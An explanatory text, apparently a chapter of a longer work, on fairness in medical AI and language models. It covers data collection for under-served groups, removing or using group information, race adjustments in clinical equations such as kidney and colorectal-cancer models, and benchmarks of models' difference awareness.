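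Skin images and speech both differ between under-served groups and the majority, and a model has to learn those differences from examples, so more data from an under-served group can help. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* cites evidence that further training on diverse images can close the performance gap between light and dark skin, and its own model was trained further on 31,219 such images. Extra recordings of African American English likewise narrowed the gap in speech recognition, as described earlier.

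Accuracy may still differ between groups when each has the same amount of data. Aggarwal's 2021 study, *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained separate models on equal numbers of images of lighter and darker skin. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that each set had 150 images and that the models for lighter skin were better at telling melanoma from another skin cancer. With so few images, the result could reflect differences in picture quality or in the particular cases, but the scaling law also predicts it if darker skin has a larger σ and so needs more images. A recent meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, still finds a gap of 0.07 in AUC between lighter and darker skin.

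Alloula and colleagues found that some groups gain nothing from a larger share of the training data, but they warn that people could misuse such findings to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups. The findings would not justify that. They concern a particular task, model and set of labels, and researchers could obtain them only because the datasets already included many members of the groups studied.

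Testing also requires enough data from a group, even if the group's share of the training data makes no difference. To measure a false negative rate of about 20% to within five points, a hospital needs roughly 250 sick patients from the group. If one in ten people in the group is sick, the hospital must examine about 2,500 of them. Speech recognition also lacks test data for some groups. The standard test recordings are mostly North American and British English, and *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) points out that they reveal little about how systems handle African accents.

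*Representation Matters* warns that targeted efforts to collect more data from a group can subject its members to extra surveillance or evade proper consent. Some projects try to address this by giving a community institution control of the data. Howard University, a historically Black university, and Google have released more than 600 hours of African American English recorded across the United States. Howard owns the recordings and controls their licensing, according to Google's *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*. One release is unlikely to be enough, because African American English varies by region and generation and its slang changes. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) argues that recognisers will need continual updates to keep up.

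## Removing group information or using it

Developers can also keep the training data unchanged and control whether the model can use information about each person's group. Fair representation learning trains a model so that its internal representation contains no information about the sensitive attribute. In group-aware prediction, developers instead supply the group as an input or fit a separate model for each group.

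Either removing group information or using it can be right for the clinic with two possible histories, whose records suggest a risk of 50% for patients with the finding in group A and 31% for those in group B. A model without group information assigns all patients with the finding the average risk of 41%, so they all get a biopsy. With a group-aware model, only those in group A get one.

If the disease really is rarer in group B, the group-aware model is better. Ignoring the group would lead to 2.25 unnecessary biopsies in group B for each sick patient found, more than the 1.5 that the doctors' 40% threshold allows. If the disease only appears rarer because sick members of group B are missing from the records, ignoring the group leads to the right biopsies.

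### When removal cannot help

Removal usually works by training two networks against each other. One learns to predict the group from the representation, while the other, the feature extractor, learns to prevent that prediction without losing the information needed for diagnosis. Zemel and colleagues introduced fair representation learning in 2013 as a way to achieve demographic parity, which means that a classifier flags the same share of every group. A classifier will do this if the representation it is built on contains no information about the group.

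Researchers later used these methods for a different purpose, to make predictions more accurate for disadvantaged groups. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue that this can work only if the training data differ from the data the model will be used on. They call removal *effective* if it deletes group information that ordinary training would have encoded, and *harmless* if the remaining representation predicts the label at test time as well as the full input would.

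The argument assumes that ordinary training encodes the features that help predict the label and ignores the rest. Formally, the model relies on a Markov blanket of Y, which is a set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting Y. In the earlier example, a shadow appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. If 10% of each group is sick, the shadow alone is a Markov blanket, because knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction. If 40% of group 1 is sick instead, the blanket must also include features that reveal the group.

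The proof uses mutual information, I(A;R), which measures how much R reveals about A. It has five steps:

1. Suppose removal is effective. In the training data, the ordinary representation reveals something about the group and the fair one reveals nothing: I(A; R_ordinary) > I(A; R_fair) = 0.
2. By the assumption, ordinary training encodes group features only if they help to predict the label, so they must help in the training data.
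3. Suppose removal is also harmless. In the test data, the fair representation is as informative as the whole input: I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A).
4. A fair representation can draw only on the disease features, X_Z, so the group features, X_A, must add nothing in the test data.
5. Group features therefore help in the training data but not in the test data, so the two distributions differ.

Researchers often split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so the two have the same distribution. There is then nothing to remove if the group features are irrelevant, and removing them lowers accuracy if they are relevant. Jones and colleagues think this explains why several large comparisons found that removal had no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

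Real networks do not fully meet the assumption. Glocker and colleagues could predict race from the features of a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about any diagnosis. Jones and colleagues accept that a model trained on too little data may also rely on irrelevant group features. Removing group information could then help by limiting what the model can learn, though they doubt this matters for large models trained on large datasets.

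Step 4 also has an exception. Suppose a scan's brightness is 0 for healthy men, 1 for sick men, 1 for healthy women and 2 for sick women, and half of each sex is sick. A brightness of 1 is ambiguous without the patient's sex. But the feature extractor could subtract 1 from every woman's reading and pass on only the result, which would be 1 for every sick patient and 0 for every healthy one. This corrected reading is enough to diagnose every patient correctly, and it contains no information about sex. If ordinary training would have encoded sex as well, removing it is both effective and harmless here, even on test data that match the training data. We can still draw the weaker conclusion that deleting information cannot make the best possible model more accurate on data like the training data.

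When prevalence differs between groups, removing group information can also destroy evidence of the disease. If 10% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 are sick, the shadow appears in 26% of group 0 and 44% of group 1. The shadow is therefore correlated with group, and a method that removes all group information has to obscure the shadow too. Some methods avoid this by removing group information only among patients with the same label.

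### Removal under distribution shift

Jones and colleagues then tested removal on data that did shift. They used the same eleven pairs of dataset and attribute as the earlier study of subgroup separability (how well an image reveals the group), and altered the data for half of the sick patients in one group. They made these patients' images less sharp to create a presentation difference, deleted the patients to create a prevalence difference, or relabelled them as healthy to create an annotation difference. They trained 660 models with either ordinary training or one of two removal methods, and tested them on unaltered data.

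Removing group information did better than ordinary training only when the images differed in sharpness and separability was high. In those cases, it made the model more accurate for the disadvantaged group. When the groups were hard to tell apart, it made the model substantially less accurate for both groups. Averaged over the three kinds of difference, removal generally did better as separability rose. When two of the eleven pairs were compared, the pair with higher separability had the better result about 80% of the time.

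One possible reason is that disease and group features are more entangled when the group is hard to recognise, so removing group features also damages disease features. But every pair with separability above 0.9 involves chest X-rays, so the type of image could also explain the pattern. The researchers also used one removal strength per method on every dataset, and a weaker setting might have done less harm on the photographs of eyes and skin.

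The loss of sharpness was spurious by design, since the test images did not have it. Real presentation differences, such as the effect of tissue density on breast scans, are often not spurious. Removing group information could then hide information that the model needs.

### Levelling down

Some methods close a gap by making the better-served group worse off, which researchers call levelling down, and sometimes they make every group worse off. In the blond-hair experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, a penalty almost removed the equalized-odds gap, but accuracy on the worst combination of sex and hair colour fell from 31% to 15%. Because almost no difference remained between the sexes, accuracy must have been about 15% for both men and women with that hair colour, whereas it had been at least 31% for each before the penalty.

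Levelling down is easier to defend when people compete for something scarce, such as a job, because what one person loses can go to another. In medical diagnosis, however, missing more disease in one group does not help patients in the other.

### Supplying the group

Giving a model group membership as an input should help only if it adds information about the label that the other inputs lack. Pfohl and colleagues simulated such cases and found that the predicted probabilities became more accurate, but sensitivity and specificity often changed in opposite directions.

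The way developers supply the group also matters. In a logistic regression, adding the group as a plain input shifts the log-odds of all its members by the same amount. An interaction term lets the weight of one feature differ between groups, and separate models let the weight of every feature differ. When Pfohl and colleagues predicted income from census records, the scores were miscalibrated for people whose race was recorded as "Other". Fitting separate models corrected this, but adding race as an input did not. However, Chen and colleagues found that each separate model learns from fewer people and may make more errors.

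### Race in clinical equations

Doctors have used group-aware formulas for decades, and some include race. The standard estimate of kidney function is based on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle. For the same creatinine level, the older equation gave Black patients an estimate about 16% higher than other patients. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the justification was a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. The adjustment made some Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were, which delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants.

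In the United States, patients can generally start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have had an adjusted estimate of 20.9 and would not yet have qualified. In 2021, a task force of American kidney specialists recommended an equation without race. Other specialties have made similar changes. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 against considering race when doctors assess lung disease.

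The kidney equation used race as a proxy for biology, but race is a poor measure of muscle. The equation adjusted the result upward for a slight Black patient but not for a muscular white one. If muscle is the reason for an adjustment, doctors can measure muscle itself or use a blood test that is less affected by it, such as cystatin C.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a case in which race is partly a proxy for data quality. They predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A family history of the disease normally signals a higher risk, but 7.2% of Black participants did not know their family history, compared with 4.4% of white participants. A smaller share of Black participants reported a family history (5.9% against 8.4%),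 although their cancer rate was slightly higher.

A reported family history predicted cancer in white participants but not in Black participants. Zink and colleagues compared a model without race to one that included race and its interaction with family history. The table gives the odds of cancer from each model. For the model without race, the odds are relative to people in the first row, and for the model with race, they are relative to white people in the first row.

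| Reported family history | Model without race | Model with race, white | Model with race, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Yes | 1.26 | 1.80 | 1.40 |

The model without race had to use one number for family history, which understated how strongly a reported history predicted cancer for white participants and overstated it for Black participants. Adding race improved calibration for both groups, because the first model had predicted too little cancer among Black participants and too much among white participants. Ranking improved only slightly, with AUC rising from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants. But among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so leaving race out could reduce the number of Black patients doctors refer for screening.

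Poor family-history records probably explain only part of that change. If 10% of the Black participants with no reported history really had one, and it raised their odds by 80%, the group's average odds would rise by about 8%, much less than the 38% in the table. Zink and colleagues suggest that unequal screening, access to care and environmental conditions also contribute. Race therefore stands for data quality in the interaction term and probably for a mixture of unmeasured circumstances in the rest of the adjustment, neither of which requires a biological difference between races.

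Better measurement would be preferable to either adjustment. Fingertip oxygen sensors, for example, are less accurate for some racial groups, and *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* links the errors to worse outcomes, including a higher risk of death. A formula could correct each group's average error, but a better sensor would also correct errors that vary within a group.

Adding race to a model can do harm when the label is biased. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* recounts a 2019 study of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm measured need by past use of health services, so it missed sick Black patients who had faced barriers to getting care. Giving such an algorithm each patient's race could help it predict lower use for Black patients, which would make the problem worse.

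### Difference awareness in language models

The same question arises for language models whenever a user mentions a group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks rewarded treating all groups alike. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models treat groups differently when they should. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. In the first half, for instance, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews.

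Their first measure, difference awareness, is the share of questions in the first half that a model gets right. The second, contextual awareness, falls when a model also distinguishes between groups where it shouldn't. Suppose a model picks the right group in 60 of 100 questions where the difference matters, and favours one group in 30 of 100 where it doesn't. Its difference awareness is 60% and its contextual awareness is 60/(60 + 30), or 67%.

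Two models from 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, had near-perfect scores on established fairness tests but seldom scored above 75% on either new measure. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness, even on factual questions. Models that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was.

Half of the question sets depend on values as well as facts. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, and the answer key counts "yes" as correct because they are under-represented. Someone who opposes affirmative action could know all the relevant facts and still score badly. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject some of the values behind these questions, and they advise against averaging scores across the sets.

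In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the value-based tests on ten models. They suspected that models recognise group differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. In their two-stage method, they first ask the model whether group membership matters, then ask for an answer. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in per cent. The "follow-up" column is the average for three prompts, two that ask for an unbiased answer and one that only repeats the question.

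| Question set | Difference awareness, asked directly | After a follow-up | Two-stage | Overall accuracy, asked directly | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 | 0.8 | 41.9 | 57.1 | 68.9 |
| Offensive phrases | 27.1 | 12.0 | 43.6 | 59.5 | 68.9 |
| Affirmative action | 76.8 | 24.8 | 89.7 | 60.4 | 51.9 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 | 11.6 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 60.5 |

Newer models can thus still have low difference awareness. The two-stage method raised it on all four sets but lowered overall accuracy on two. On affirmative action, the model classified group membership as relevant in 97% of questions, compared with half in the answer key. Its accuracy on equal-treatment questions fell from about 44% to 14%. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the correct first-stage classifications, overall accuracy rose to 85.9%, so its main difficulty on this set was identifying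 when group membership is relevant.

The explanation fits the other sets less well. On offensive phrases, GPT-5.6 Luna was 69.0% accurate with the correct first-stage decisions and 68.4% accurate with every decision reversed, so the decisions contributed almost nothing to the improvement on that set.

These scores also depend on how researchers format the questions. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested 13 models with 22 combinations of answer format and order. For a typical model and question set, the format accounted for 90% of the variation in difference awareness, and differences between repeated runs accounted for the rest. Because this figure describes variation within a single model, it does not show that format matters more than the choice of model. The models' rankings also changed greatly with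 the format, so small differences between models are hard to trust.

### The case for ignoring groups

A rule that the group must never affect the answer is easy to check, because an auditor can change the group and see whether the output changes. If a model may use the group, someone has to decide when it should, and the results above suggest that models do this badly. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, whether answering various questions correctly required recognising group differences. It answered yes for 88.6% of the questions, but the correct figure was 50.2%.

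Training a model to recognise differences can also teach it to stereotype. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on explanations written by a stronger model. Its decisions improved, but some of its explanations became more harmful. In one example, it correctly said that a Catholic diocese could favour Catholics for a job in religious education, but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. The researchers then trained it on safer explanations for the cases they had flagged, which cut such cases by 73%. The final model was 68.8% accurate, up from 39.0% before any of this training.

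Models can learn group differences without anyone intending it. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to give more helpful answers, using a second model to score them. The scoring model tended to rate identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. During training, the answers became more helpful overall, but the model increasingly treated people differently by race and sex on requests where neither mattered.

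People may also use a legitimate exception to justify an illegitimate one, and the law may not permit even the legitimate one. American federal law generally prohibits discrimination by race or sex, with many exceptions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recent decisions, including the Supreme Court's ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, favour ignoring groups, but they argue that these decisions do not necessarily prohibit group-aware algorithms.

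The categories are unstable too. Zink and colleagues counted anyone who chose "Black" on a form as Black, even if they also chose another race, but counted people as white only if they chose no other race. They left out everyone else, who made up less than 5% of the sample. The participants joined between 2002 and 2009, mostly through community health centres in twelve southeastern states. An estimate from this sample may be wrong for a recent immigrant in another region who ticks the same box.

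These are good reasons to ignore the group unless someone can justify using it, but weaker reasons for never using it, because leaving it out does not guarantee equal treatment. The cancer model without race underestimated risk for Black participants, and a diagnostic model can often detect a patient's group from the scan. Forbidding group differences also leads to wrong answers to factual questions about law or employment.

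Demir and colleagues combine a general rule with exceptions. They sorted about 2,500 pairs of prompts, identical except for race or sex, by whether the answers should be the same, should differ, or could be either. For pairs that should get the same answer, their best method swaps the words that identify the group so that both sets of answers appear to address the same person. It then scores both sets under the same prompt and penalises any difference between their average scores.

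This slowed the growth of unwanted differences but did not prevent it. When the researchers applied their methods only to the pairs that should get the same answer, answers that needed group information did not get worse. They concede that sorting the pairs involves contestable value judgements, and they tested only two racial groups and two sexes.

Clinical equations allow a more direct check, because doctors eventually learn who became ill. A health system could test whether adjusting for race still makes predictions more accurate for its own patients, and whether a direct measurement would make the adjustment unnecessary. For example, if clinics started recording family history equally well for everyone, the interaction between race and family history should shrink, and developers could remove it.
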